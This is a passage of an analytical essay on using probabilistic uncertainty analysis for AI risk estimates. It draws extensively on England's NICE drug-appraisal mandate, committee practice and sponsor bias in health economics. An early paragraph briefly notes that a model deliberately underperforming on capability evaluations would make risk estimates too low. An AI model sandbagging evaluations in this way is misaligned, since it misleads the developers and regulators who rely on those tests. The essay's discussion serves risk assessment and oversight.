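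In AI risk models, much of the shared knowledge comes from experts. Someone who is pessimistic about one step of an attack is often pessimistic about the others. Murray and colleagues preserve this pattern by taking all the inputs in each draw from the same expert. Suppose one expert puts the probability of each of three steps at 1% and another puts each at 10%. If the analyst multiplies each expert's answers and then averages the two results, the risk is about 5 in 10,000. If the analyst instead averages the experts' answers for each step and then multiplies, it is only about 1.7 in 10,000.

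Murray and colleagues leave out some dependencies, such as the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it, although better odds would presumably attract more attackers. They also assume that the model evaluations behind their estimates are accurate. If evaluators failed to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperformed, every risk estimate based on those evaluations would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this error, if included explicitly, would dominate every other input. It would have the same role as the premise in Anthropic's argument that its models lack strong covert capabilities.

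### Why changing one input at a time is not enough

A developer could try to avoid this with a deterministic sensitivity analysis. In the three-factor example, varying one probability from 0.001 to 0.1 while keeping the other two at 0.01 would move the result from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. Varying either of the other two would give the same range. The developer could then truthfully report that no plausible change to any single input takes the risk above the threshold, even though there is a 17% chance that the risk is above it.

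Changing one input at a time misses cases where two or three inputs are moderately high together. If all three inputs are at 0.03, well inside their ranges, the risk is 2.7 in 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, the full range is √3 times as wide as the range from changing one input if the inputs are independent, and three times as wide if they are fully dependent.

Setting every input to its upper value overstates the risk. It gives a risk of 1 in 1,000, but if the inputs are independent, only about one draw in 450 would exceed that. A board that saw only this figure might reject a model it should accept.

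Removing the uncertainty from one input may not help much either. If the developer learned that the first probability was exactly 0.01, the chance of exceeding the threshold would fall only from 17% to 12%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach of Murray and colleagues to nine kinds of cyberattack and finds a similar pattern. Four factors determine the total risk from each kind of attack, and no single factor was enough to explain the spread in the total. In almost every case, the spread also grew as the AI's assumed abilities increased, so the total was most uncertain for the most capable models, which matter most.

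### Does a probability already contain the uncertainty?

Some people object that a distribution over the probability of a catastrophe adds nothing. The catastrophe will either happen or not, they argue, and a probability of 1.9 in 100,000 already expresses the developer's uncertainty about which. The philosopher Henry Kyburg made a general version of this argument in *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987). He showed that ordinary probabilities, derived from a single joint distribution over everything uncertain, can always replace probabilities of probabilities.

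The argument is correct for a single decision that nobody can postpone or reverse. Pearl, in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), compares an ordinary coin with one made in a crooked gambler's basement. If he had to bet on the next toss and didn't know which way the second coin might be biased, he would treat both as fair. Similarly, a board that must make an irreversible decision today and cares only about expected harm needs just the mean.

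But the board first has to get the mean, and multiplying median estimates doesn't give it. In the example, the result is off by a factor of 19. This reply is weaker if the developer estimates the mean of each input and the inputs are independent, because the product of those means is then the mean of the product, and no simulation is necessary. In the example, each input has a mean of 0.0266, and 0.0266³ is 1.9 in 100,000. Yet experts who give a "best guess" may well mean the median or the most likely value, and multiplying even true means gives the wrong result when the inputs depend on one another.

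The mean probability of one event also doesn't determine the probability of several occurring together. Pearl mentions a defective machine that produces 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. A coin from this machine has a 50% chance of landing heads once, but a 49.5% chance of landing heads twice in a row, compared with 25% for a coin known to be fair. A regulator could face the same problem with a model that thousands of companies use. If the model's failures come from one hidden flaw, they will tend to occur together, and the regulator couldn't tell that from an average failure rate.

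The spread matters most when a decision can wait. Pearl uses the statistician Bruno de Finetti's explanation that being unsure of a probability means expecting that further facts could change it. In one example, a football team's chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players get a bonus. The chance ranges from 40% to 70%, with a mean of 53% and a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points. After an official confirms that the star will play and the forecast points to rain, the mean rises only slightly, to 55.6%, but the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points because fewer facts could now change the estimate.

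Pearl also cites a doctor whose patient has a 10% chance of stomach cancer. Before asking any questions, the doctor may reasonably refuse to order an invasive examination. If the chance is still 10% after many questions, the examination may be the right choice, because more questions would make little difference. The same probability can support different actions, depending on how much the doctor could still learn by asking questions.

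In Pearl's view, a model that shows what an event depends on already contains the spread in the event's probability, and he doesn't conclude that second-order probabilities need a special notation. His view suits a reporting obligation well, because it means the developer should publish its estimate along with the conditions that would change it.

Pearl's account also shows a weakness in such an obligation. He repeats de Finetti's warning that someone can produce any spread around the same mean by choosing which conditions to list. A developer could average over the possibility of hidden capabilities, leave that possibility out of the list, and report a narrow distribution with a correct mean. Two companies with the same beliefs could publish very different ranges unless a rule names the conditions that every developer must vary. No such list covers the chance that the model itself is wrong.

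### What more evidence would be worth

The gain from learning more before a decision has a standard measure, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If a is the action, θ is the unknown quantity and V is the value of the outcome, then

- EVPI = E[max V(a, θ)] − max E[V(a, θ)]

where each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is the average result if the developer learns θ and then chooses the best action. The second is the result if it has to choose the action that is best on average, without knowing θ.

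Suppose deploying a model would bring $400 million in benefits, an accident would cost $10 billion, and delay would have a value of zero. If the mean probability of an accident is 3%, the expected loss is $300 million. Deployment is then worth $100 million on average, so it is better than delay.

Now compare two developers who both report this 3%. The first has studied the risk so thoroughly that no further test could change its estimate, so more information about the probability is worth nothing to it. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is harmless and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that makes the probability of an accident 30%. If the second developer could find out which is true, it would deploy a harmless model and gain $400 million, or hold back a flawed one and avoid an expected net loss of $2.6 billion. Its expected gain would then be 0.9 × $400 million = $360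 million, so the EVPI is $360 million − $100 million = $260 million. The second developer should accept a delay for testing if the delay costs less than the information is worth, even though its mean risk is the same as the first developer's.

Real tests are imperfect, so the EVPI is an upper limit on what a test is worth. A test that detects the flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm is worth $208 million to the second developer.

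Reversibility is valuable for the same reason. Suppose the second developer can start with a limited release that brings a tenth of the benefit, carries a tenth of the risk and reveals whether the flaw exists, and then continues only if the model is harmless. The expected value of this plan is $334 million, compared with $100 million for a full release that can't be reversed, such as publishing the model's weights. The first developer wouldn't gain in this way, because a limited release would teach it nothing. If a regulator saw only "3%" from both companies, it couldn't tell which one to ask to start with a limited release.

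Murray and colleagues propose using quantitative models to choose tests. A sensitivity analysis can show which input raises the upper end of the risk range most, and a comparison of expert estimates can show which disagreement matters most. A developer could then spend its testing budget on those inputs first.

The value of a test also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, of which the second developer would bear only $2 billion and the public the rest. Immediate deployment would then be worth $340 million to the company, and perfect information only $20 million. With the same distribution, the company would have little reason to wait for a test that society should value at up to $260 million.

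## What happened when England's drug assessor made it compulsory?

England's drug assessor, NICE, has required probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA), the health economists' name for uncertainty propagation, since 2004. Most analysts soon complied, but many did the hardest parts badly, and in the early years NICE's committees seem to have found simpler analyses more useful.

### How NICE decides

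NICE weighs the extra cost of a new treatment against the extra health it brings. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which give less weight to years lived in poor health, so two years at half of full health count as one QALY. If a drug costs £10,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY, it costs £20,000 per QALY gained.

A committee compares this figure with a threshold range, because money spent on one treatment isn't available for other patients. Until 2026 the range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a drug was supposed to cost less than the lower limit, but if it fell within the range, the committee also considered other factors, such as uncertainty and how innovative the drug was. In April 2026, after a government decision, NICE raised the range to £25,000–£35,000.

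PSA gives the committee a probability as well. In each draw, the computer calculates the extra cost and the extra QALYs, and then the net benefit at a given threshold:

- Net benefit = threshold × extra QALYs − extra cost

At a threshold of £30,000, the drug above has a net benefit of £15,000 − £10,000 = £5,000. The share of draws with a net benefit above zero is the probability that the treatment is cost-effective. Analysts repeat the calculation for many thresholds and plot the results as a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. They use net benefit because the cost per QALY can be misleading. A treatment that saves £10,000 but loses half a QALY also has a ratio of £20,000 per QALY, although it makes patients worse off.

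The curve shows how likely a treatment is to be worth its price, but not how much the health service would lose if it isn't.

### Why NICE required it

NICE issued its first guidance on methods in 2001. *NICE Guidelines For Economic Evaluation* (Sculpher, Claxton and colleagues, 2004) describes it as very general, with few requirements for analysts. A parliamentary committee recommended an update in 2002, and in April 2004 NICE published a guide built around a reference case, a set of methods that analysts had to follow in at least one analysis. The reference case included probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) for parameter uncertainty. Analysts who couldn't follow the reference case could still submit their work, but they had to justify the departure and quantify the uncertainty it added. The paper lists PSA as one of two areas of controversy in the new guide.

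Claxton, Sculpher and colleagues, several of whom had helped to write the guidance, defended the requirement in a 2005 paper subtitled "not an optional extra". According to *Sensitivity analysis in economic evaluation* (Andronis, Barton and Bryan, 2009), they argued that PSA was central to NICE's decisions and that changing inputs by hand couldn't show how uncertain a decision was. They said that changing many inputs by hand could take much longer than running a simulation, and that nobody could interpret the results if the inputs were correlated.

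*Probabilistic analysis and computationally expensive models* (Griffin, Claxton, Sculpher and colleagues, 2006) describes two things a decision-maker needs. The first is the expected net benefit of each treatment. An analyst who enters only best estimates will usually get the wrong average if the model's result isn't simply proportional to its inputs, as the AI developer did by multiplying three medians. The second is a measure of how uncertain the decision is, so that NICE can judge whether more research would be worthwhile.

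#### The objections

Some health economists thought the work was often unnecessary. Barton, Bryan and Robinson wrote in 2004 that analysts need not go to the considerable effort of building a joint distribution if a correctly specified model supports the same decision even after extreme changes to its inputs. Claxton and colleagues doubted that analysts could always identify the most extreme combination of inputs, because complicated correlations can make this impossible. Still, Barton and colleagues' exception seems sensible where it applies. An AI developer has little to gain from a simulation if its model includes all the important pathways and shows that a risk stays far below the limit even with every input at its worst plausible value.

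Computing time was also a problem for some models. A patient-level simulation follows imaginary patients one by one, and a PSA has to simulate the whole group again for every draw. With 10,000 patients and 1,000 draws, that means 10 million simulated patients. Griffin and colleagues reviewed NICE appraisals from around the time of the mandate and found PSA for only one of six patient-level models, but for 16 of 24 models that track groups of patients together. The analysts usually gave no reason for leaving it out. Griffin and colleagues thought that faster computers, simpler models or emulators (statistical approximations of a slow model) could solve the problem. AI risk models like those of Murray and colleagues run quickly enough to avoid it.

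Critics also worried that analysts would choose distributions arbitrarily and assume inputs were independent. Claxton and colleagues acknowledged that others had identified both as limitations of PSA. But an analyst who enters a single number makes a much stronger assumption, because it leaves no room for error in that input. A reviewer can at least dispute a stated distribution. NICE later told analysts to base their distributions on the available evidence and to consider formal expert elicitation where data were lacking.

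The hardest objection to answer was that PSA came without a rule for deciding, for example, whether NICE should fund a treatment with a 60% chance of being cost-effective. Sonnenberg and colleagues had warned in 1994 that nobody had established how best to interpret such results in decision analysis. But deterministic sensitivity analysis has the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out in the same year that no standards existed for how much a result could vary and still count as "robust".

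One school of health economists would fund a treatment whenever its average net benefit is positive, however uncertain that average is. This is called the "irrelevance of inference" argument. Andronis and colleagues agree that NICE should refuse a treatment whose average cost per QALY is above the threshold, unless other considerations justify a higher threshold. But when the average is below the threshold and further research would be worth its cost, they see a strong case for refusing routine use and allowing the treatment only within research. A committee may find it hard to withdraw a treatment after approving it, and patients who can already get the treatment may not join a trial.

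On this view, the committee needs to know what further evidence would be worth and what it would give up by acting before that evidence arrives. It does not need a minimum probability that every treatment must reach.

### What the analysts did

Andronis and colleagues audited the reports behind NICE's 15 most recent "multiple technology" appraisals. NICE commissions an independent academic team to do the economic analysis for this type of appraisal. The treatments ranged from drugs for Alzheimer's disease to surgery for haemorrhoids.

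| What the analysts did | Reports |
|---|---|
| Ran a deterministic sensitivity analysis | 15 of 15 |
| Ran a PSA | 13 of 15 |
| Changed several inputs together by hand | 3 of 15 |
| Calculated any value of information | 2 of 15 |
| Clearly explained their choice of distributions | 1 of 13 with a PSA |
| Took account of correlations in the PSA | 1 of 13 with a PSA |

Within a few years of the mandate, PSA had become normal practice among these teams. Of the two that left it out, one used a manufacturer's model whose structure was not public, and the other used a patient-level model.

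The teams chose very different distributions for similar inputs. Between them, they used lognormal, gamma, normal and triangular distributions for costs, and ten different kinds for the progress of a disease. Andronis and colleagues suspected that the choice often made no material difference to the result, but they didn't test this. Most teams based at least some of their distributions on published values, although assumptions were also common.

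The neglect of correlations is more worrying. Correlation can widen the range of a result, as in the three-factor example of an AI catastrophe, but it can also narrow the range if two inputs that rise together push the result in opposite directions. A reader who doesn't know how the inputs are related can't tell whether a published range is too wide or too narrow. Only the team that assessed ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug, used joint distributions to account for correlations.

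The teams did better at running the simulation. Five used only 1,000 draws, but that is enough to estimate a probability near 50% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Increasing the number to 100,000 would reduce the standard error but would not correct a result that was wrong because the inputs had been treated as independent.

Simpler methods were no more transparent. When the teams changed one input at a time, it was unclear in eight reports how they had chosen at least one of the cost ranges, and in seven they used arbitrary percentage changes. Anyone who wants to drop PSA because its distributions are arbitrary would therefore also have to justify the ranges in the simpler method, such as varying a cost by 20%.

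The audit covered only academic teams that NICE had hired, not manufacturers, who have a stronger motive to choose favourable inputs. Andronis and colleagues also worked from the written reports without inspecting the models. Even so, the audit suggests that if an AI regulator simply required a simulation, most developers would probably run one, but the regulator would still have to ask where the distributions came from and which inputs should vary together.

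### What the committees used

Andronis and colleagues then read the guidance that NICE published on the same 15 topics, concentrating on the part where the committee explains its decision. The committees often discussed uncertainty, especially about how well a treatment works in the long term and how it affects quality of life. But this part of the guidance gave a range of results in only two of the 15 documents, and both ranges came from deterministic analyses. The range for ezetimibe was £24,000 to £43,000 per QALY. Every sensitivity analysis that a committee explicitly mentioned was deterministic, and the committee had found it helpful.

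In two appraisals, the committee cited uncertainty about cost-effectiveness as one reason for refusing a particular use of a treatment. One refusal concerned ezetimibe taken with a statin, and the other concerned a group of drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. The independent assessment of the arthritis drugs contained no PSA, so the committee evidently recognised that the evidence was weak without needing a simulation.

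Committees liked deterministic analyses partly because they helped them decide which patients should get a treatment. Cost estimates for one class of Alzheimer's drugs ranged from £23,000 to £35,000 per QALY for people with moderate disease, and from £56,000 to £72,000 for people with mild disease. A single probability for all patients would have hidden this difference. Another committee approved implants for a type of brain tumour only where surgeons had removed at least 90% of the tumour, because treating that group cost £23,100 per QALY. An AI company often has a similar choice, since it can offer a model only to vetted customers or switch off a risky function. It would need to know which conditions of use lower the risk, as well as how uncertain the total risk is.

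A committee could also decide against such a distinction because of the spread of results. Temozolomide, another treatment for brain tumours, appeared to be much better value for patients in one state of health than for those in another. But the committee saw that the confidence intervals for the treatment's effects in the two groups overlapped, and the assessors expected the intervals for the cost estimates to overlap too. The committee therefore decided not to treat the groups differently.

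NICE's staff write these documents after the meetings, and Andronis and colleagues caution that the text may not reflect what persuaded the members. A committee could have studied a PSA closely without mentioning it. But if the PSA had often been decisive, it would probably appear in at least some of the explanations.

#### What committee members thought

Andronis and colleagues also used interviews with 28 committee members from an earlier project, *The use of economic evaluations in NHS decision-making* (Williams, McIver and colleagues, 2008). The interviews took place in 2003 and 2004, mostly before the guide that made PSA compulsory came out. They show how members saw PSA when they met it only occasionally, so they can't show that committees failed to understand it after years of practice.

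Only 11 of the 28 said anything relevant about uncertainty or sensitivity analysis. They included all six methodologists, such as economists and statisticians, but three of the 13 doctors. The questions were about economic evaluation in general, so people who didn't mention uncertainty weren't necessarily indifferent to it. But the split suggests that a few specialists did most of the thinking about it.

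Several of those who discussed PSA strongly supported it because they didn't want to base decisions on point estimates alone. But some thought the published intervals were too narrow, because analysts had given distributions to only some inputs. Acceptability curves confused people, including some who understood how analysts made them. One member complained that there was no agreed cut-off and that, after seeing the curves, "nobody is really much the wiser". Another thought a plain confidence interval would probably be enough.

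One member would have preferred a treatment costing £31,000 per QALY, with a range of £28,000 to £33,000, to one costing £28,000 with a range of £12,000 to £60,000. That is reasonable for someone who dislikes risk, but the "irrelevance of inference" school would choose the second treatment because it is better on average. Their position is easier to defend for a health service than for AI. The health service funds many treatments, so its overestimates and underestimates will partly cancel out, but an AI developer can't offset one catastrophe against several releases that went better than expected.

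Williams and colleagues also studied four local NHS committees. Economic analysis was central to NICE's appraisals, but the local committees rarely considered cost-effectiveness. They focused on clinical benefit and the effect on budgets, and had little capacity to find or interpret economic studies. NICE could use complicated analyses because it had economists on its committee and paid academic teams to produce or check the work. If AI developers had to send distributions to an agency without similar expertise, the agency would probably behave more like the local committees.

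### Was there a 40% rule?

Adalsteinsson and Toumi (2013), in *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis*, looked for the decision rule NICE had never stated. They searched NICE's website for appraisals that mentioned PSA, found 31 assessments that gave a probability of cost-effectiveness, and compared each probability with NICE's decision. Where an appraisal gave probabilities for several thresholds, they ranked it by the probability at the lowest threshold.

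| Probability of being cost-effective | Recommended | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 2 | 8 |
| Above 40% | 17 | 4 |

Adalsteinsson and Toumi concluded that NICE tended to want a probability of at least 40%, and they advised companies to pay more attention to PSA. The pattern is clear enough, but 31 decisions are too few to distinguish a 40% cut-off from one at 30% or 50%. The 40% cut-off correctly predicts 25 of the decisions, compared with 26 for 30% and 24 for 50%.

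The probabilities also refer to different thresholds, from £15,000 to £70,000 per QALY. Adalsteinsson and Toumi rank the eye drug pegaptanib by its 17% probability at £20,000, although its probability at £30,000 was 58%. Their table gives a probability at £30,000 for 22 of the assessments, which allows a fairer comparison. Among these, NICE recommended 11 of the 15 treatments above 40% and one of the seven below. The pattern remains, but NICE now appears to have rejected three drugs with probabilities of 74% to 81%.

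The table has errors too. It gives somatropin, a growth hormone, a 22% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY, 95% at £30,000 and 100% at £5,000. The last threshold should be £50,000, as in the paper's text. More importantly, the table lists adalimumab for psoriasis as rejected, with a probability of 16%. NICE's 2008 guidance, TA146, recommended the drug for adults with severe psoriasis when standard treatments had failed or were unsuitable. With this correction, three of the ten treatments below 40% were recommended, and it is no longer true that NICE rejected everything below 20%. NICE often recommends a treatment for some patients and not others, as it did here, so a single "yes" or "no" may not apply to the same group as the probability beside it.

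Most appraisals are missing from the study. NICE had published more than 250 by then, and about two-thirds of Adalsteinsson and Toumi's search results gave no probability. If committees or their staff were more likely to report a probability when it supported the decision, the pattern would look stronger than it was.

The four rejections above 40% may be the most useful cases. NICE's committee considered the economic evidence on imatinib uncertain, found uncertainties in the model for ranibizumab, and doubted how the cost per QALY had been calculated for dasatinib and everolimus. Dasatinib's 81% probability of being cost-effective came from a simulation that assumed the model was right, so a committee that doubted the model had no reason to accept the figure. Similarly, an AI developer who reported 95% confidence that a risk was below the limit would still have to persuade the regulator that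 its model of the risk was sound.

### Did the spread matter by itself?

Committees could have produced this pattern without looking at PSA at all, because the probability depends heavily on the cost estimate. Suppose two drugs each add half a QALY, and one costs £20,000 per QALY and the other £40,000. At a threshold of £30,000, their average net benefits are £5,000 and −£5,000. If net benefit follows a bell curve, the probabilities that they are cost-effective are:

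| Cost per QALY | Standard deviation of £5,000 | Standard deviation of £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 84% | 60% |
| £40,000 | 16% | 40% |

A committee that looked only at cost per QALY would accept the first drug and reject the second. Someone who compared its decisions with the probabilities would find that it had accepted the drug with the higher probability. Adalsteinsson and Toumi recognise that the two measures are probably highly correlated, but they didn't use a statistical model to separate the measures' effects. Their study therefore gives little support to its abstract's claim that the cost estimate "was not a robust driver of decision-making".

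The example also shows why 40% would be a bad cut-off. More uncertainty moves every probability towards 50%, so under this rule a company with a poor drug would benefit from vague evidence. The £40,000 drug would clearly fail if its costs and benefits were well known, but with the wider spread its probability is just over 40%, so it would pass. This can't happen with a cut-off above 50% if the spread is symmetrical, because more uncertainty only makes the cut-off harder to reach. An AI regulator that required, for instance, a 95% probability that the risk is below a limit would give developers a reason to reduce their uncertainty.

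Studies that use the cost per QALY directly explain NICE's decisions about as well. Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *The Influence of Cost-effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions*, analysed all the decisions that NICE had published by December 2011. As Dakin and colleagues report, cost-effectiveness alone correctly predicted 82% of them, and few other variables made a significant difference. The 40% cut-off predicted 81% of the decisions in its much smaller sample. Dakin and colleagues also estimate how the chance of rejection rose with cost:

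- 25% at £27,000 per QALY
- 50% at £40,000 per QALY
- 75% at £52,000 per QALY

NICE was thus more generous than its official range suggested, although its committees may have had reasons that the variables didn't capture, such as uncertainty. Dakin and colleagues didn't include a measure of how uncertain or robust the clinical evidence was, because they thought researchers had not yet found a proper way to measure it. Their result therefore can't show that committees ignored uncertainty.

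An earlier study, Devlin and Parkin's *Does NICE have a cost-effectiveness threshold* (2004), did find that cost-effectiveness, uncertainty and the burden of disease together explained NICE's decisions better than cost-effectiveness alone. But they had circulated the work as a discussion paper before NICE made PSA compulsory, so the mandate can't have been what made those committees aware of uncertainty.

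Together with the two refusals that Andronis and colleagues found, this suggests that NICE's committees cared about uncertainty. But none of these studies establishes that the spread calculated in a PSA independently affected their decisions, and Adalsteinsson and Toumi found no comments on the spread of PSA results in the appraisals they reviewed. To test for such an effect, a researcher would need to compare treatments with similar costs per QALY but different spreads, and check whether committees rejected the more uncertain ones more often.

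PSA also rarely led to the analysis of further research that its defenders had in mind. NICE's 2004 and 2008 guides both suggested, but did not require, value-of-information methods for showing how much each input contributed to the uncertainty of the decision. Only two of the 15 teams in the audit, those assessing heart devices and haemorrhoid surgery, included any such analysis. The PSA that NICE required was the more laborious step. A team with a working PSA already has most of what it needs to estimate the value of perfect information, since every draw gives the net benefit of each option.

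### What NICE requires now

NICE has kept the mandate and made it more detailed. In its current manual, which it last updated in March 2026, NICE asks analysts to:

- choose distributions that represent the available evidence, and justify them
- consider how inputs are correlated, and state the assumptions clearly
- run enough simulations to keep random error small
- give the probability that the treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, and the probability that it isn't
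- assess how much different kinds of uncertainty affect the result, and point out any that further evidence is unlikely to reduce

The first two requirements correspond to the worst failings that Andronis and colleagues found in their audit. NICE had introduced similar wording by 2008. The audit covered the early years of the mandate, so practice may have improved since.

NICE now also relies on PSA for the main estimate. Unless the model is linear, the committee should base its preferred cost per QALY on a probabilistic analysis where possible, and analysts have to justify using a deterministic one. This rule follows from one of the original arguments for PSA, that the simulation corrects the average. A committee can benefit from that correction without understanding an acceptability curve or looking at the spread of results.

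The manual also says committees should consider the spread of results. It keeps deterministic analysis for identifying the inputs that matter most, and addresses doubts about the model's form mainly by asking for separate scenarios. An analyst can't avoid PSA by choosing a model that is too slow for it. But NICE makes some allowance for effort. For example, it accepts that when many scenarios are plausible, producing probabilistic results for all of them may be impractical.

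The manual's section on uncertainty calls for the probability that NICE would decide differently if it knew the true cost-effectiveness of each treatment. It does not mention value-of-information analysis, which also accounts for how much would be lost by deciding wrongly. A 30% chance of a wrong decision may be trivial if the loss would be small, but unacceptable if it would be large. An AI rule that required only the probability of exceeding a risk limit would also leave out the size of the loss.

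#### What uncertainty costs a company

NICE's threshold range lets committees take uncertainty into account without setting a minimum probability. A committee that doubts the evidence can set the highest acceptable cost per QALY near the bottom of the range. For a drug that adds half a QALY, lowering this figure from £35,000 to £25,000 reduces the extra cost that NICE will accept from £17,500 to £12,500 per patient. This gives the company a financial reason to provide better evidence.

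Committees do use this freedom. Kievit, Ackermann and colleagues studied 53 appraisals from the year before the range changed (*NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*) and found that committees routinely stated an acceptable cost per QALY, such as "around £20,000", and cited the manual to justify it. Bean, Monteil and Hewitt looked at 12 positive recommendations under the new range (*How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds*). The acceptable figure was in the middle of the range in five cases, towards the upper end in three, towards the lower end in two, above the range in one and below it in one. Both studies come from consultancies, and neither reports how much of this variation was due to uncertainty. Twelve cases is also a very small sample.

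An AI regulator could similarly apply a stricter risk limit when the evidence is weak. NICE's committees set their figures in pounds, at least roughly, so a company can see how much its evidence lowered its figure from the top of the range. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, lets developers describe their safety margins in words alone.

The requirement doesn't seem to have overwhelmed NICE. In 2004, Sculpher and colleagues put its output at around 20 technologies a year. It now recommends around 70 medicines a year, which is 91% of those it considers. Fees from companies help pay for the appraisals, and NICE can draw on clinical trials that measure the main inputs directly.

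## How do those who submit the analysis bias it?

The academic teams in the 2009 audit had nothing to gain from NICE's decisions. But in 2005 NICE introduced a faster procedure, the single technology appraisal, in which the company that makes the drug submits the main analysis. An AI developer would be in that company's position, estimating the risk of a product it wants to release. For years, drug companies and banks have been tempted to bias their analyses, and researchers have measured some of the results.

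### Gaming, convenience and error

An analysis can turn out too favourable or too confident because someone made a mistake, took a shortcut or wanted that result. Mistakes probably hurt the company about as often as they help it. Shortcuts tend to narrow the uncertainty range no matter who takes them, because each distribution and correlation takes work to estimate and people leave some out. Deliberate bias is probably more common when the company has more to gain, and researchers can look for that pattern across many submissions.

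Regulators can seldom identify gaming in a single submission. Even the academic teams in the 2009 audit mostly ignored correlations, so a regulator who found the same omission in a developer's analysis couldn't infer bad faith. Honest mistakes can also favour the company, because colleagues will probably recheck an analyst's alarming result, while a reassuring result may go straight into the report.

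A regulator can demand a correction without knowing why an analysis is biased, but the reason affects how well better guidance will work. Better guidance should reduce mistakes and shortcuts, but a company that is gaming the analysis will look for gaps in it.

### What a few choices can do

Take the earlier three-factor example, with best estimates of 0.01 and a threshold of 1 in 100,000, and suppose the inputs really have a correlation of 0.5. The developer could report a much lower chance of exceeding the threshold than it should:

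| What the developer does | Reported chance of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|
| Uses the correlation of 0.5 | 25% |
| Treats the inputs as independent | 17% |
| Keeps the correlation but gives one input no distribution | 17% |
| Keeps the correlation but halves every best estimate | 10% |
| Assumes independence, fixes one input and halves every best estimate | 1% |
| Varies every input by only 30% either way | 0% |

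The developer could defend several of these choices. Perhaps nobody has measured the correlation, one input may have no data behind it, and 0.005 is well inside each input's range. But assuming independence, fixing one input and lowering the best estimates together reduce the reported chance from 25% to about 1%, and the developer would still have run a simulation with stated distributions. If it varied every input by up to 30%, the highest risk the simulation could produce would be 0.013³, or 2.2 in a million, so no draw could reach the threshold.

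Health economists have published analyses with some of these faults. *A systematic review of health economic evaluations of proton beam therapy* (Jones, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examined seven studies of this expensive form of radiotherapy. Six included a probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA), but only two performed and reported it suitably. In a study of breast cancer, Mailhot Vega and colleagues gave distributions to only three inputs. In a study of liver cancer, Leung and Chan varied every input by 30% either way instead of using data to set the ranges.

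Using the same percentage for every input assumes that the analyst knows a price no better than a guessed survival rate. The simulation then can't show which input most needs better evidence, because the inputs differ only in how strongly they affect the model's output. These were journal articles, not submissions to a regulator. Jones and colleagues don't accuse anyone of trying to mislead, and convenience could explain both cases.

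### What companies left out in South Korea

*How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis* (Bae, Lee and Bae, 2022) reviewed 50 submissions made between 2014 and 2018 by drug companies that wanted South Korea's national health insurance to pay for their products. At the time, the guidelines required a deterministic sensitivity analysis of every uncertain input but only encouraged PSA. Forty-nine submissions contained the deterministic analysis, and 18 contained a PSA. In England, where PSA was compulsory, nearly all the audited teams had supplied one. The two groups differ in other ways too, but encouragement alone evidently wasn't enough to get most companies to supply a PSA.

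Even the compulsory analysis, which was deterministic, had large gaps. Only 26 of the 50 submissions (52%) varied relative effectiveness (how much better the drug works than the alternative), and only 29 (58%) varied the model's assumptions. Of the 18 PSAs, 17 included uncertainty about costs, but only 10 included relative effectiveness. Bae and colleagues didn't review the PSAs in detail, so the other eight may have captured uncertainty about the drug's effect through different inputs. If they didn't, they treated the most important claim about the drug as certain.

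Companies chose 48% of their input ranges arbitrarily, for instance by adding and subtracting 20%. The share was 78% for the use of health services and their unit costs. Only 14% of all ranges came from confidence intervals. The rest came from other sources, which the companies may have selected to suit themselves. Bae and colleagues cite a similar review in France, where 43% of submissions didn't justify the ranges around their estimates.

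The companies reported 1,236 tests, or about 25 per submission. Some were of little use for judging uncertainty. In 16 submissions, for example, the companies varied the price of the drug, which they can set themselves.

A more important question was what happens after a clinical trial ends. A trial may last two years while the model covers a lifetime, so the company has to choose a curve to extend the results. Nineteen submissions tested other ways of extending the results, but eight that relied on such curves did not. When companies tested alternatives, the cost per QALY changed by a median of 11.8%, and by less than 25% in three-quarters of the tests. An earlier study by Kearns and colleagues found a change of 46.2%, but it used hypothetical data. Bae and colleagues doubt that the companies tested a wide enough range.

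A company could report only small changes by trying several curves and leaving out those that made a large difference. The review can't show whether any company did this, because it covers only what companies submitted. But companies did have a motive to report less uncertainty. Bae and colleagues, drawing on their experience of the committee, write that it tended to request more data or give a negative appraisal when uncertainty strongly affected the result. When a developer extrapolates from test results to real use, it could likewise report only the assumptions under which its model still looks safe.

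### Do sponsors get better results?

If companies bias their analyses, the studies they pay for should make products look like better value. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, an article by a critic of this kind of modelling, describes a *BMJ* study of 8,192 cost-effectiveness analyses published between 1976 and 2021. Industry sponsored 30% of them. The cost per quality-adjusted life year was below $50,000 in 79% of the sponsored analyses and 65% of the others.

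The difference can be greater for a single class of drug. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* reports that every company-sponsored study in its review of these cholesterol drugs favoured the statin concerned, in some cases over a competitor's statin. If two rival companies each favoured their own statin over the other's, both could be right only if they studied different patients, doses or prices.

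Sponsorship doesn't always make a measurable difference. *Taking stock of cost-effectiveness analysis of healthcare in China* found no association between the cost per QALY and either industry sponsorship or industry authorship, after allowing for study quality. The comparison covered 208 estimates for treatments that were both more effective and more expensive than the alternative.

Readers also can't tell a biased study by checking whether it contains a sensitivity analysis. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* reviewed 150 economic studies of cancer care and found that sponsorship was related to their conclusions about cost but not to whether they included a sensitivity analysis. Almost half of the studies had none.

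The gap in the *BMJ* study could have causes other than biased models. Companies may pay for studies mainly when they expect a good result, or may not publish unfavorable results. They can also set a price that keeps the cost per QALY below a known threshold. Separating these explanations requires seeing what happens when an independent team changes a company's model of a particular drug.

### What independent reviewers changed

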